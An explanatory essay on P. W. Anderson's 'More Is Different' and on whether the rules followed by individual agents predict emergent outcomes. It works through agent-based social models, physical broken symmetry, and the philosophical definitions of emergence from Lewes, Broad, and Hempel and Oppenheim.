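# Anderson's "More Is Different" and whether the rules of individuals predict emergent outcomes in agent-based social models

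## What does it mean to predict a society from its individuals?

An agent-based model is a computer model in which many individual agents follow stated rules and interact, while a researcher observes the patterns that form in the group. Social scientists have used such models to study the distribution of wealth, traffic jams, epidemics and the segregation of neighbourhoods. The models also bear on the older question of whether someone who knows the parts of a system can work out what the whole will do. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist P. W. Anderson argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to rebuild the world from them. This claim is hard to test in real societies because nobody knows the laws of individual behaviour in full, whereas in an agent-based model the rules are known because the programmer wrote them.

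The party game Heroes and Cowards is a small example. Each player randomly picks one other person in the room as a friend and another as an enemy. Cowards try to keep the friend between themselves and the enemy, while heroes try to stand between the two. On Complexity Explorer, a teaching site of the Santa Fe Institute, a lecturer turns the game into a program in NetLogo, a language for agent-based models. If F is the friend's position and E is the enemy's, a hero turns towards the midpoint, (F + E)/2, and a coward turns towards F + (F − E), the point as far beyond the friend as the friend is from the enemy. The agents do nothing except take a short step in that direction, look again and take another.

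If all the agents are heroes, the crowd collapses into a ball in the middle of the screen. If all are cowards, they scatter. The lecturer on Complexity Explorer explains both results in a couple of sentences, and a careful reader of the rules might have guessed them. When the program instead makes each agent a hero or a coward at random, some runs end in a spinning dot. In others, a group freezes in place, forms a spiral, wanders about as a flock, or stretches into a "slinky" that bounces from edge to edge. Even the programmer, who knows both formulas, cannot tell from them which of these will appear.

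NetLogo produces its random numbers by a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed. The Complexity Explorer lecturer shows that the same seed with the same number of agents produces the same pattern every time. The programmer still has to watch the run to find out what happens, but chance is not the reason, because the starting conditions and rules determine the whole run.

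### What the modeller writes down and what comes out

Joshua Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, listed the features that distinguish agent-based models from most economic ones. The agents differ from one another, whereas macroeconomists often let a single "representative" agent stand for everybody. No central controller directs them. They occupy an explicit space, such as a landscape, a grid or a social network, and interact mainly with their neighbours. Modellers commonly also limit the agents' information and computing power, though Epstein treats that as a separate assumption. Groups may still influence their members, as when newborn agents take on norms that earlier agents created through their interactions.

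Epstein calls the modeller's input a microspecification. It covers everything a modeller must state to run the model: the agents' rules, who meets whom, the order in which they act and the starting state. Modellers themselves lose sight of how much this includes beyond the rules. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) updates a standard format for describing such models. The format requires modellers to list every kind of entity and its variables, to state which entity does what and in what order, and to give the starting state, any outside data and each sub-procedure. Early published descriptions often left out so much that no one else could rebuild the model. Grimm and colleagues attribute this to modellers describing the story in their heads, and offer the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think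 the model does". A full description of a typical model runs to five or ten pages. The companion *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Railsback, Ayllón and colleagues, 2020) sets the standard that a reader should be able to reproduce the entire model from the written text.

The game shows that an outcome can depend on the world the agents move in as well as on their rules. By default, the NetLogo world wraps round, so an agent that walks off the right-hand edge reappears on the left, and the cowards roam all over it. When the lecturer switches wrapping off, without changing any agent's rule, the world has walls and the cowards end up along them.

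A macro property is a feature of the population as a whole. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, Julie Zahle gives examples that include a group's literacy rate, its suicide rate and the density of its social network. Modellers more often study the degree of segregation in a city or the size of a riot. In Heroes and Cowards, one macro property is the crowd's spread, which could be measured as the players' average distance from its centre, and no single player has a spread. Researchers disagree about which properties belong to individuals. Zahle reports that many individualists count social roles, and some count norms, as properties of individuals, while their opponents count both as social, so the two camps often talk past each other.

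The modeller also chooses which macro property to predict, and some are much easier to predict than others. For example, it is easier to predict that the heroes will bunch together than where in the room they will do so.

### Three descriptions of the parts

Whether the whole follows from the parts depends on how much a person puts into "the parts". Three descriptions are in common use, running from the thinnest to the fullest:

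- (a) isolated individuals: what each person is like when studied alone;
- (b) responding individuals: each person together with the rule by which that person reacts to others;
- (c) the full microspecification: the responding individuals plus the network that connects them, the order of action, the starting state and the surroundings.

A researcher using only description (a) would bring the players into the room one at a time and measure how fast they walk and how well they see. The researcher would learn nothing about scattering, because a coward chooses where to move based on the positions of a friend and an enemy. Thomas Hobbes proposed reasoning about society in a similar way, starting from people who had "sprung out of the earth" like mushrooms, with no prior ties to one another. Joseph Heath, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, calls this approach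 atomism. An atomist first gives a complete psychology of people before they have any social life, then deduces what they will do when they meet.

Geoffrey Hodgson argues in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* (2007) that nobody has yet explained a social phenomenon from individuals alone. The sociologist Lars Udéhn had offered general equilibrium theory, in which prices balance supply and demand across all markets, as an example of such an explanation. Kenneth Arrow, one of the theory's founders, disagreed because a price mechanism is already a social arrangement. Hodgson adds that trade presupposes enforced property rights and some form of communication. He offers no proof and calls his claim a "folk theorem". It is a fairly persuasive judgement on the explanations social scientists have produced so far, but it does not show that description (a) must always fail.

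Under description (b), the researcher knows each player's formula, including who is a hero and who is a coward. Each formula refers to other people ("if my friend is here and my enemy there, I go that way") but doesn't specify who they are. In a group of ten, each player can choose a friend and a different person as enemy in 9 × 8 = 72 ways, so the same ten formulas allow 72 to the tenth power, or about 3.7 billion billion, possible networks. Each network allows infinitely many starting positions.

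Description (c) adds the missing information. The Complexity Explorer lecturer says the result of the mixed game depends on where the agents started and exactly which of them became heroes. Order also matters because NetLogo agents take turns moving, so later agents react to the new positions of those that moved earlier.

Hodgson distinguishes individuals alone from individuals plus the relations between them, and complains that many writers never say which they mean. For agent-based models, his "relations" need to be divided again, into how a person is disposed to respond to a friend and the friend's actual situation, such as standing by the door.

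### Four senses of "predict"

The word "predict" is just as elastic. People use it for four different achievements.

| Sense | What it takes | Example from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Deduce in principle | The outcome follows logically from the description of the parts, whether or not anybody ever draws the conclusion | Given the program and the seed, only one arrangement of players is possible at step 10,000 |
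| Compute by running | Somebody runs the model step by step and looks | The lecturer presses "go" and a spiral forms |
| Find a shortcut | A formula or theorem gives the macro outcome without a run through every step | Geometry rules out that a crowd of heroes will spread |
| Forecast a real society | Somebody says correctly what actual people will do, before they do it | A guest names the shape that forty people at a party will form |

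For agent-based models, deducing an outcome in principle is close to computing it. Joshua Epstein argues that every run of such a model corresponds to a strict logical deduction, even when the model uses randomness, because the computer generates its random numbers by a deterministic procedure. But an outcome can be deducible even if nobody ever computes it, whereas finding the arrangement at step 10,000 by running the model requires going through all 10,000 steps.

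A researcher can avoid those steps with a geometric argument. If an elastic band were stretched round a crowd of heroes in a walled room, the midpoint between any two players would lie inside it, so every hero would always be walking towards a point inside the band. As long as the heroes' steps were small enough that nobody overshot, the band would never have to stretch. The argument holds for any number of heroes, any network and any starting positions, so it needs only description (b). It fails once a coward joins, because the point beyond the friend may lie outside the band.

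It also doesn't prove that the heroes end up in one clump, and they need not. Suppose six heroes are divided into two groups of three, and each player's friend and enemy are the other two members of the same group. Each trio closes in on itself, and the room ends up with two clumps. Predicting the number of clumps therefore requires knowing the network, which is part of description (c). To say whether the individuals "predict" the outcome, we have to specify which description, which sense of "predict" and which macro property we mean.

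Forecasting is harder than the other senses of prediction because the rules must also be true of people. Epstein describes how a team of archaeologists and modellers tried to simulate the history of the Anasazi, farmers who lived in Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800 to 1300 AD and then disappeared from it. The team reconstructed water, soil and drought for each hectare and each year, placed artificial households where the real ones had stood in 800, gave them plausible rules for choosing homes and fields, and ran the model. The simulated population rose and fell at the right times, with a steep decline around 1300, but it was generally too large, and the artificial Anasazi never left the valley. Epstein took this to mean that the land could have gone on supporting some people, so institutions or culture probably played a part in the departure.

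The model's computation worked, but its rules did not accurately describe the people. The team also already knew the history it was trying to reproduce, which made the task easier than forecasting. *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels* (2019), a review for conservation scientists, argues more generally that small changes to the starting conditions or the rules can have large effects later, so agent-based models are often better for exploring possible mechanisms than for predicting real behaviour.

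### Reductionism and the two individualisms

Reductionism is the view that the laws of the parts govern the behaviour of the whole, with no additional fundamental forces or laws. In a society, the parts are people. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Methodological individualism* (2008), compares reductionism about societies with the view that mental states reduce to facts about the nervous system, or living things to the chemistry of their cells.

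Two doctrines about individuals and society are easily confused. Ontological individualism is the claim that societies consist of nothing but individuals and their relations. Methodological individualism is the claim that social scientists should explain social facts by facts about individuals and their relations. Steven Lukes, in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (1968), regarded it as a truism that society is made up of people, but objected to writers who thought the doctrine about explanation equally obvious. The economist Ludwig von Mises wrote, under the heading of methodological individualism, that "the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal", but as Hodgson observes, this is a claim about what exists, not about how to explain it.

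One can accept the doctrine about what exists and reject the one about explanation. Heath considers the fall in violent crime in the United States in the 1990s. Suppose statisticians traced it to there being fewer young men. That would be a discovery even if nobody ever learned what the remaining offenders were thinking, and a person could accept it as a complete explanation while agreeing that crime consists only of the acts of people. In *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?* (2014), the philosopher Brian Epstein (not the Epstein who modelled the Anasazi) reports that many theorists deny the doctrine about explanation, while nearly everyone accepts the one about what exists.

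In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009), Brian Epstein argued that ontological individualism is false unless it is weakened to the claim that everything is physical. Francesco Guala's *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* (2022) replies to Epstein's later work, which argues from social facts that depend on material things as well as on people. Guala thinks this argument relies on too broad a notion of social fact.

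A version of that dispute arises even in the game, because the walls of the room are not individuals but still affect where the cowards end up. Apart from such surroundings, an agent-based model satisfies the ontological doctrine by construction, because the programmer put in agents and their relations and added no separate social force. This makes the models useful for Anderson's question, since the reductionist's premise holds in them and people can still dispute whether it allows prediction.

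Neither doctrine is about prediction. Friedrich Hayek, an economist who championed the individualist method, gave the example of a path through a wood. Each walker takes the easiest way and makes it slightly easier for the next, until there is a path that no one designed. The walkers' choices explain the path completely, but accepting this doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether someone who knew the walkers could have predicted its route in advance.

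## What did Anderson argue in "More is different"?

In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson wrote about matter and argued against other physicists. He was a theorist of solids who divided his time between Bell Laboratories and the University of Cambridge, and he shared the 1977 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on magnetism and on electrons in disordered materials. The article expanded a lecture he had given at the University of California in La Jolla. Anderson dated the lecture to 1967, both in a note to the article and in a 1991 magazine column, but Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025) date it to 1969 in *Philip Warren Anderson*, a memoir of their former teacher.

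### Who does fundamental research?

The physicist Victor Weisskopf had distinguished "intensive" research, the search for fundamental laws, from "extensive" research, the explanation of phenomena by known laws. He counted high-energy physics and much of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. Anderson had recently heard a leader in materials science quote this distinction at a meeting on "fundamental problems in condensed matter physics" (the physics of solids and liquids) and urge the audience to accept that few or no such problems remained.

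Reductionism is the view that the same fundamental laws govern everything from metals to minds. "We must all start with reductionism, which I fully accept", Anderson wrote, but he rejected a conclusion many physicists drew from it, that only the people studying those laws were doing fundamental work and everybody else was applying the results. That conclusion follows only if a scientist who has the laws of the parts can work out the behaviour of the whole from them. Anderson called this extra assumption constructionism and denied it. The ability to reduce everything to simple laws, he wrote, "does not imply the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe".

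He then arranged the sciences in a hierarchy, in which the basic entities of each science obey the laws of the one below. Many-body physics, the study of large collections of interacting particles, sits above particle physics, with chemistry, molecular biology and cell biology above it in turn. Anderson left a gap in the list there, then placed psychology above physiology and the social sciences above psychology. He denied that any of these sciences is just an applied version of the one below. He argued that each stage requires new laws and concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as at the stage before.

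Anderson assumed that ordinary matter obeys electrodynamics and quantum theory at every size, and argued that large pieces of it still behave in ways that nobody would expect from small ones. His argument did not rely on the fact that a change of scale sometimes brings in different basic laws, as when physicists need general relativity for the cosmos and quantum mechanics for atoms. The rules also stay the same in an agent-based model, however many agents the programmer adds.

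### From ammonia to crystals

Anderson's physical argument depends on symmetry. He calls a system symmetric if it looks the same from different viewpoints. The laws of ordinary matter are highly symmetric because they do not distinguish left from right, or one place or direction from another. A symmetry is broken when the laws have it but an object that obeys them does not.

Anderson began with ammonia, a molecule that had puzzled him as a graduate student. Chemists describe it as a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged, so the molecule should have an electric dipole moment, with one end negative and the other positive. But his professor was teaching a proof, based on the symmetry of space and time, that nothing has a dipole moment.

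The professor's proof covered only stationary states, which do not change over time, and an ammonia pyramid does change. The nitrogen atom moves through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side by quantum tunnelling, which lets a particle cross an energy barrier it lacks the energy to climb. This turns the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> times a second. A stationary state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids, whose dipole moments cancel. Averaged over time, the ammonia molecule is therefore as symmetric as the laws of physics.

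Anderson then considered heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide (PH<sub>3</sub>, or phosphine) has the same pyramid shape as ammonia, with phosphorus in place of nitrogen, and he wrote that it inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate. Later work shows that this rate is too high by a factor of about a billion. Tunnelling splits a molecule's energy level into two, and the gap between them gives the rate of inversion. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, calculated that the gap in unexcited phosphine is at most 10<sup>-10</sup> cm<sup>-1</sup> (a spectroscopic unit of energy). That corresponds to about three inversions a second, whereas Anderson's figure implies three billion. Experimenters had looked for the splitting for more than 80 years without seeing it.

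The correction makes Anderson's sequence steeper, which helps his argument, but it also shows that the number of parts has little to do with the sequence's first steps. Phosphine has four atoms, like ammonia, but inverts much more slowly because it is heavier and its barrier to inversion is much higher and wider.

Experimenters had not measured any inversion in phosphorus trifluoride (PF<sub>3</sub>), which has heavy fluorine atoms in place of the hydrogens, although Anderson was sure that in theory it would invert. He thought it no longer made sense to expect inversion in sugar, which has about 40 atoms per molecule. Living organisms make sugar molecules that all spiral the same way, and these never flip, either by tunnelling or through thermal motion. A reaction near thermal equilibrium instead produces equal numbers of left- and right-handed molecules. Anderson described the symmetry laws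 as "not repealed, but broken", since the symmetry survives in the average over many molecules but no single molecule has it.

The same effect occurs in crystals, without any living organism. Many crystals have a dipole moment in every repeating unit. Reversing all the dipoles leaves the crystal's energy exactly the same, so the laws of physics do not determine which version occurs. But a crystal is so big that no thermal or quantum force will turn one version into the other in a time comparable to the age of the universe. *On emergence from the perspective of physical science* (Moon and LaRock, 2017) uses magnets, which behave similarly, to explain Anderson's 1984 definition of broken symmetry. The equations for a magnetic material are the same for every direction in space. When the material is hot, its tiny component magnets point every way, and the whole is as symmetric as the equations.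 When it cools, that state becomes unstable and the tiny magnets line up along one direction, which the equations do not specify.

### The infinite-size limit and the two impossible things

Anderson's main example of why large systems are hard to derive from the fundamental laws was the atomic nucleus. Physicists had pictured it as a featureless round ball until the early 1950s, when they realised that some nuclei behave as if they were shaped like a football or a plate. They needed no new fundamental law for this, but Anderson thought these shapes would have been extremely difficult to derive from the existing laws. He called the realisation an inspiration that suddenly made everything fit.

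Anderson reasoned that three, four or ten particles whirling round one another have no definite shape. Physicists can define "football-shaped" rigorously only for a body with infinitely many particles, which they call the infinite-size limit and write as N → ∞, where N is the number of particles. In practice, they work out which energies a large football-shaped body would absorb and emit, then recognise a blurred version of that pattern in a real nucleus. Anderson wrote that someone with only the fundamental laws and a computer would have to do "two impossible things" to get the same result: solve a problem with infinitely many bodies, then apply the answer to a finite one.

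The limit is just as important for phase transitions such as freezing, which are mathematically sharp only in an infinite system. Anderson argued that in this limit matter settles into states that in a sense violate the symmetries of its microscopic equations, though he noted that no law of nature is really violated. It is energetically favourable for the parts to keep fixed relationships with one another, so the body responds to outside forces only as a whole, which is why solids are rigid.

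New behaviour is not always hard to foresee. Anderson conceded that scientists had deduced the regularity of crystals in the mid-nineteenth century without complicated reasoning. But superconductivity, in which some materials lose all electrical resistance when very cold, took much longer to explain. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in mercury in 1911. By the later 1920s physicists had quantum mechanics, which Anderson thought gave them every fundamental law they needed to explain it. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did not publish their explanation, in which electrons move in pairs, until 1957. Anderson counted 30 years between having the laws and explaining the phenomenon.

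Even then the explanation relied partly on an assumption that had not been derived from the laws. As Chandra and colleagues recount, the 1957 theory assumed that the attraction pairing the electrons was strong enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. In about 1960 Anderson and a French graduate student, Pierre Morel, explained how this was possible. The repulsion acts immediately, while the atoms of the metal respond slowly to a passing electron, so their pull on the next electron outlasts the repulsion.

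Anderson added that an intelligent gaseous being on Jupiter might find ordinary crystals more baffling than superfluid helium, which flows without friction. People find crystals unsurprising because they have seen them. How predictable a whole seems therefore depends on what the predictor has seen as well as on the laws.

### Impossible in principle, or only very difficult?

Anderson's article can be read as claiming either that the behaviour of the whole does not follow from the laws of the parts, or that it does follow but nobody can carry out the derivation, at least not without a new idea. His wording does not settle which he meant. He called the computer's two tasks "impossible", but deriving the shape of nuclei "extremely difficult" and synthesis in general "all but impossible". The effort to explain superconductivity, his best example, succeeded.

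Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, defend the reading that Anderson saw only a practical obstacle to deducing higher-level laws from lower-level ones. They are nuclear physicists who work with effective field theories, which describe a system using the objects that matter at a given scale. An effective field theory of nuclei refers to protons and neutrons but not to the quarks inside them. The symmetries of the quarks' laws restrict which terms the theory may contain, and physicists either measure the terms' coefficients or calculate them from the lower-level theory. Luu and Meißner take Anderson's claim that each level can require "a whole new conceptual structure" to mean that it can require a more convenient description of this kind. They point out that he fully accepted reductionism and never said the higher level could not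 be deduced from the lower in principle.

Moon and LaRock defend a stronger reading. They argue that Anderson's claim is about more than the limits of human knowledge, and that some large-scale properties cannot be reduced to the parts. They cite his language about "entirely new" properties and laws at each level, and his refusal to rank one level as more fundamental than another. But the passage they quote joins sentences from different pages of the article and ends with the remark that the whole becomes very different from the sum of its parts. In the original, that remark begins "In this case" and follows Anderson's statement that physicists now understand, "at least in principle", the role of this kind of broken symmetry in inert matter. In context, the remark supports Luu and Meißner's reading.

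Chandra and colleagues also lean towards the strong reading. They write that, for Anderson, collective phenomena "cannot be deduced from their fundamental parts", and that he refuted the reductionist approach to science. The disagreement is partly about words, because they use "reductionism" to mean the idea that a scientist who has broken everything into its smallest components can then reconstruct it, which Anderson called constructionism.

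Philosophers have accused Anderson's followers, the "New Emergentists", of pointing to the practical difficulty of deriving a large system's properties and then claiming that those properties are new in some deep metaphysical sense. Hu (2012), in *Emergence*, quotes a doctoral thesis by Paul Mainwood that describes this charge. Mainwood himself proposes counting a property as novel if and only if it is practically impossible to derive it from the microscopic ones. This definition keeps the word "novel" but gives up the claim that derivation is impossible in principle.

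In 2020, physicists were still arguing about whether superconductivity could be derived from its parts. George Ellis, who defends strong emergence (the view that some properties could not be deduced from the parts even in principle) in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020), predicted that neither Luu and Meißner nor their colleagues would ever derive superconductivity's tested properties "in a strictly bottom up way". In *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2020), Luu and Meißner replied that they had no such derivation and did not expect to produce one themselves. They rightly added that their failure would not confirm strong emergence. They also pointed to progress elsewhere, such as a 2011 calculation that used the interactions of protons and neutrons to derive an excited state of carbon that stars need to make the element. That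 result shows that such a derivation is less difficult than it once looked for a nucleus of twelve particles, but a superconductor has vastly more.

Anderson's later statements favour the stronger reading. Chandra and colleagues note that the word "emergence" never appears in the 1972 article; Anderson took it up afterwards. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) described broken symmetry as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to show the "emergent property" of a new symmetry, and explained that emergent properties do not exist in the system beforehand. In a later book, quoted in *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, he called broken symmetry "the clearest instance of the process of emergence" behind the article.

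He made his strongest claim in 1995, when he introduced a scientific meeting on complexity. *Laws of complexity are emergent* (2011), a physics blog post, reproduces the passage. Anderson wrote that emergent phenomena do not violate the microscopic laws, but do not appear to follow logically from them either. He argued that the same large-scale laws turn up in different materials. Electrons in a metal, atoms of helium-3 and the particles in a neutron star all form pairs in the way Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer described. Similarly, engineers can build a computer from relays, vacuum tubes or transistors, and the rules of computation stay the same.

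These examples show that nobody can work backwards from the behaviour of the whole to the nature of the parts, but they do not show that the parts leave the whole undetermined. Someone who knows only how a transistor behaves cannot say what a box of transistors will compute, because that depends on the wiring. Someone who also has the wiring diagram and the starting state can work it out. Behaviour that does not follow from the laws of the parts alone may still follow from the laws and the arrangement together, as it does in an agent-based model once the modeller has given the full microspecification. Anderson's 1995 remark is true of the laws alone, but he gave no reason to extend it to cases where the arrangement is also specified.

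Anderson's 1972 argument therefore shows that predicting large-scale behavior from fundamental laws is difficult, not that it is impossible in principle. A later undecidability proof, which builds on his article, concerns what no algorithm can do. Physicists before Anderson had said that the laws of chemistry were known and only the equations were too hard to solve. Anderson added that scientists often need a new idea, such as a shape or a pairing, before they know what to calculate. He challenged his readers to start from quantum mechanics and predict how ammonia inverts without using the molecule's lopsided pyramid shape, even though no stationary state has that form.

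The phosphine calculation is a good test of the challenge. Sousa-Silva and colleagues numerically solved the quantum equation for the motion of the molecule's atoms. They got the same inversion gaps, to four significant figures, whether or not they had first adjusted the molecule's energies to fit measured spectra. So for four atoms, working forward from the laws succeeds. But the group reached the symmetric answer by starting from the lopsided shape. They first built their list of 16 billion spectral lines by treating phosphine as a rigid pyramid that never inverts, and only later allowed it to turn inside out.

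### Does the argument carry over to societies?

Anderson put the social sciences at the top of his hierarchy but gave no argument about them. He suggested some intermediate steps between crystals and living things, such as structures that are regular but carry information (DNA, or a line of type) and processes that pulse regularly in time. He described going further as piling "speculation on speculation". He then warned that there may well be "no useful parallel" between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in "truly complex cultural and biological ones".

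Anderson allowed one possible exception. He thought that, in general, scientists can take a system apart much more easily than they can put it together. Taking things apart is also useful, and biologists had learned a great deal by reducing genetics to biochemistry. In 1991 he was just as cautious about the new science of complexity, which he supported. He feared it might end up like earlier "premature and intellectually lightweight" attempts to find one structure for every subject. He welcomed cases where the same idea turned up in two fields, but thought researchers should not force it.

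Anderson's argument about broken symmetry applies to agent-based social models only where the agents' rules have a symmetry. Suppose the drivers in a village must settle on driving on the left or the right. Each morning every driver does what most drivers did the day before, except that each of them, independently, makes a mistake one time in ten. This rule treats left and right alike. The custom changes sides only when more than half the drivers make a mistake on the same morning. With three drivers, this happens about once every 36 days. With 11 drivers, the average wait is about nine years, and with 101 it is about 10<sup>24</sup> days, far longer than the age of the universe. Like Anderson's sugar molecule, a large village gets stuck on one side, although its rule favours neither.

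Someone who knows the drivers' rule can predict, without running the model, that about nine in ten drivers will keep to the same side and that a large village will in practice never switch. They cannot predict which side from the rule alone, because that depends on the first morning. In Heroes and Cowards, the players' formulas treat clockwise and anticlockwise alike, so every game that ends in a spiral has a mirror-image game whose spiral turns the other way. But broken symmetry does not explain why some mixed games end in a spiral and others in a flock.

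The infinite-size limit is even less useful outside physics. With infinitely many drivers the custom would never change, but with 101 it is already stable enough for any practical purpose. A modeller also doesn't face the two impossible things, because a computer can simulate 101 drivers exactly, and "the side most drivers chose" has a precise meaning for any odd number of drivers, whereas a nucleus of ten particles has no precise shape.

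The rest of Anderson's argument does not depend on physics. Adding people greatly increases the number of possible arrangements (ten players can form billions of billions of networks), and what each person does depends on what the others do. New concepts are still needed, though in a weaker sense. Nothing in the heroes' and cowards' formulas refers to spirals, and the lecturer had to watch the screen before calling one pattern a "slinky". The computer produced the pattern without that concept, but people need it to describe the pattern and to look for a shortcut that would predict it.

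McKenzie (2025) observes in *Emergence* that solids and liquids, unlike brains and economies, are simple enough for detailed and definitive analysis. McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its individual parts do not, and reports that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Anderson's crystals fit this definition because a single atom has no lattice, yet nineteenth-century scientists deduced the regularity of crystals.

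Some social scientists have claimed more than Anderson did. *Why do we need agent-based macroeconomics?* describes the collective behaviour of a complex system as partly unpredictable and also "not attributable to the laws of local interaction". Its example is Thomas Schelling's work on segregation, in which the outcome differs from what individuals intend. But in an agent-based model, even an unintended outcome results from the agents' rules and starting state. Anderson accepted reductionism, so he could have agreed that such an outcome is hard to predict, but not that the rules and starting state fail to account for it.

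Anderson closed with two examples that he said came from economics. One was Karl Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones, an idea that Hodgson, in *The Concept of Emergence in Social Science*, traces to G. W. F. Hegel. The other was an exchange between two novelists in 1920s Paris, in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answers that yes, they have more money. Hemingway's reply sounds like a put-down, but next to Anderson's title it becomes an explanation of why the rich are different. The exchange is not much help as a guide to societies, though, because it concerns one person with a lot of money, whereas Anderson's physics concerns many parts acting on one another.

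## What do people mean when they call a property emergent?

Philosophers had been arguing over the word "emergence" for half a century by the time Anderson took it up. They never agreed on a definition, and a property that is emergent under one definition is often not emergent under another. A simple model of a traffic jam shows the differences.

### A jam on a ring road

In a simple traffic model, 60 cars are on a circular road divided into 100 spaces, each big enough for one car. At each tick of a clock, all cars with an empty space directly ahead move forward one space, and the rest stay put. Only one car can enter each of the 40 empty spaces per tick, so at least 20 cars must be standing still at any moment. Cars leave a queue at the front and join it at the back, so the queue drifts backwards around the road although no car reverses.

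With 40 cars instead of 60, any queue present at the start eventually dissolves, and from then on every car moves at every tick.

Traffic researchers use richer models, in which cars can travel at several speeds and drivers sometimes brake at random. Joshua Epstein lists traffic jams among the patterns that modellers have produced from individual behaviour. He cites a 1994 model by Kai Nagel and Steen Rasmussen that reproduced how often jams of different sizes occur on real roads.

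### Sums, clocks and silver chloride

The English philosopher George Henry Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), divided effects into resultants and emergents. A resultant is the sum or difference of the forces that produce it. A planet's path, for example, combines its forward motion with its motion towards the sun. Lewes thought a resultant could always be traced in its components because they are "homogeneous and commensurable", meaning they are of one kind and share a common measure. An emergent arises when unlike things combine, as when oxygen and hydrogen form water, and it is neither their sum nor their difference. Lewes allowed that someone might one day find a formula for the process that makes water. John Stuart Mill had already drawn much the same distinction, so Lewes mainly contributed the word "emergent".

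The ring road fits this scheme badly. The total distance the cars cover in one tick is the sum of their individual distances, so it is a resultant. The queue's backward drift looks emergent, because forward movements cannot add up to a backward one. But the cars are all alike, and Lewes expected emergents to come from unlike things.

Few people used Lewes's term for about forty years, until Samuel Alexander and C. Lloyd Morgan revived it. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad borrowed it from them in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925) and replaced the test of adding with a test of deducing. Suppose a whole consists of parts A, B and C in a certain arrangement. One of its properties is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" with a different arrangement.

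A clock's behaviour is not emergent in this sense. Someone who had never seen a clock could work out what it would do from its construction and from what springs and wheels do elsewhere. Broad's most plausible example of emergence was silver chloride. As far as anyone knew in 1925, chemists could learn its properties only by studying samples of it, not by studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds.

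Broad needed the words "in other wholes" because if he had written only "in isolation", every property would have been emergent, including the clock's. He concluded that nobody can predict any whole merely from its parts taken separately and their arrangement. He imagined measuring the flow from each of two taps separately. Together they may not deliver the sum, because they may share a pipe. Even adding the flows requires a rule for combining the parts, and people learn such rules by watching parts act together.

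The jam is like the clock. A driver alone on the ring never stops, so a researcher who studied only lone drivers would have no reason to expect a queue. But a researcher who watched two cars would soon see that a driver waits when the space ahead is full. If drivers respond to nothing else, this rule and the starting positions are enough to deduce what 60 cars will do. The jam would be emergent in Broad's sense only if drivers in heavy traffic followed some rule that could not be discovered in lighter traffic. We would have to study real drivers to find out whether they do.

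Broad distinguished properties that are hard to deduce from those that are impossible to deduce more clearly than Anderson later did. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemistry is purely mechanical, the archangel could deduce that ammonia is a gas that dissolves readily in water without ever observing any. If the properties of compounds are emergent, the archangel would have to study samples to learn this. Broad thought that the archangel could not predict ammonia's smell in either case.

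In Broad's view, the parts still fix an emergent property. Silver and chlorine combined in the right way always have the properties of silver chloride, but the law connecting the elements to those properties is a separate law of nature. He called laws that link one level of organisation to the next "trans-ordinal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* points out that Broad intended a claim about the world but used a test about knowledge.

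Broad's chemical example did not last. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms, and chemical behavior soon looked much more like a clock's, which can be deduced from its parts. Broad lost his best candidate for an emergent property, though his definition was unaffected.

### Emergent relative to what?

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that calling a property emergent, with no further detail, is an incomplete statement. They said the same of calling an event unpredictable, which they compared to calling a line parallel without naming a second line. They wanted anyone who called a property emergent to specify three things.

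Whether a property is called emergent depends partly on what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules.

Whether a property counts as emergent also depends on which attributes of the parts a person may use to derive it. Kurt Grelling noticed that if every property of hydrogen is allowed, one of them is that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. The liquidity of water then follows, and by the same reasoning nothing is ever emergent. If too few attributes are allowed, properties count as emergent too easily. For example, the voltage of a set of batteries would be emergent if a person could use only the voltage of each one, because it also depends on how they are connected.

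For Hempel and Oppenheim, whether a property counts as emergent also depends on the theory used to predict it. Broad had thought it useless to compare compounds with their elements in search of a general law that would predict a new compound's properties. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that Dmitri Mendeleev had done this sort of thing. In 1871 he used regularities among the known elements to predict an undiscovered one, along with several properties of its compounds. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886.

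Hempel and Oppenheim define a property as emergent relative to a theory, a choice of parts and a list of attributes if we cannot use that theory to deduce it from those attributes of those parts. A property can therefore stop being emergent when the theory improves. They thought the older idea of absolute unpredictability encouraged "an attitude of resignation" among scientists.

The jam on the ring road is emergent relative to a list of only each car's top speed, but not relative to one that contains the drivers' rule and their starting positions. Such lists can cover the facts about isolated individuals, the facts about responding individuals, or the full microspecification.

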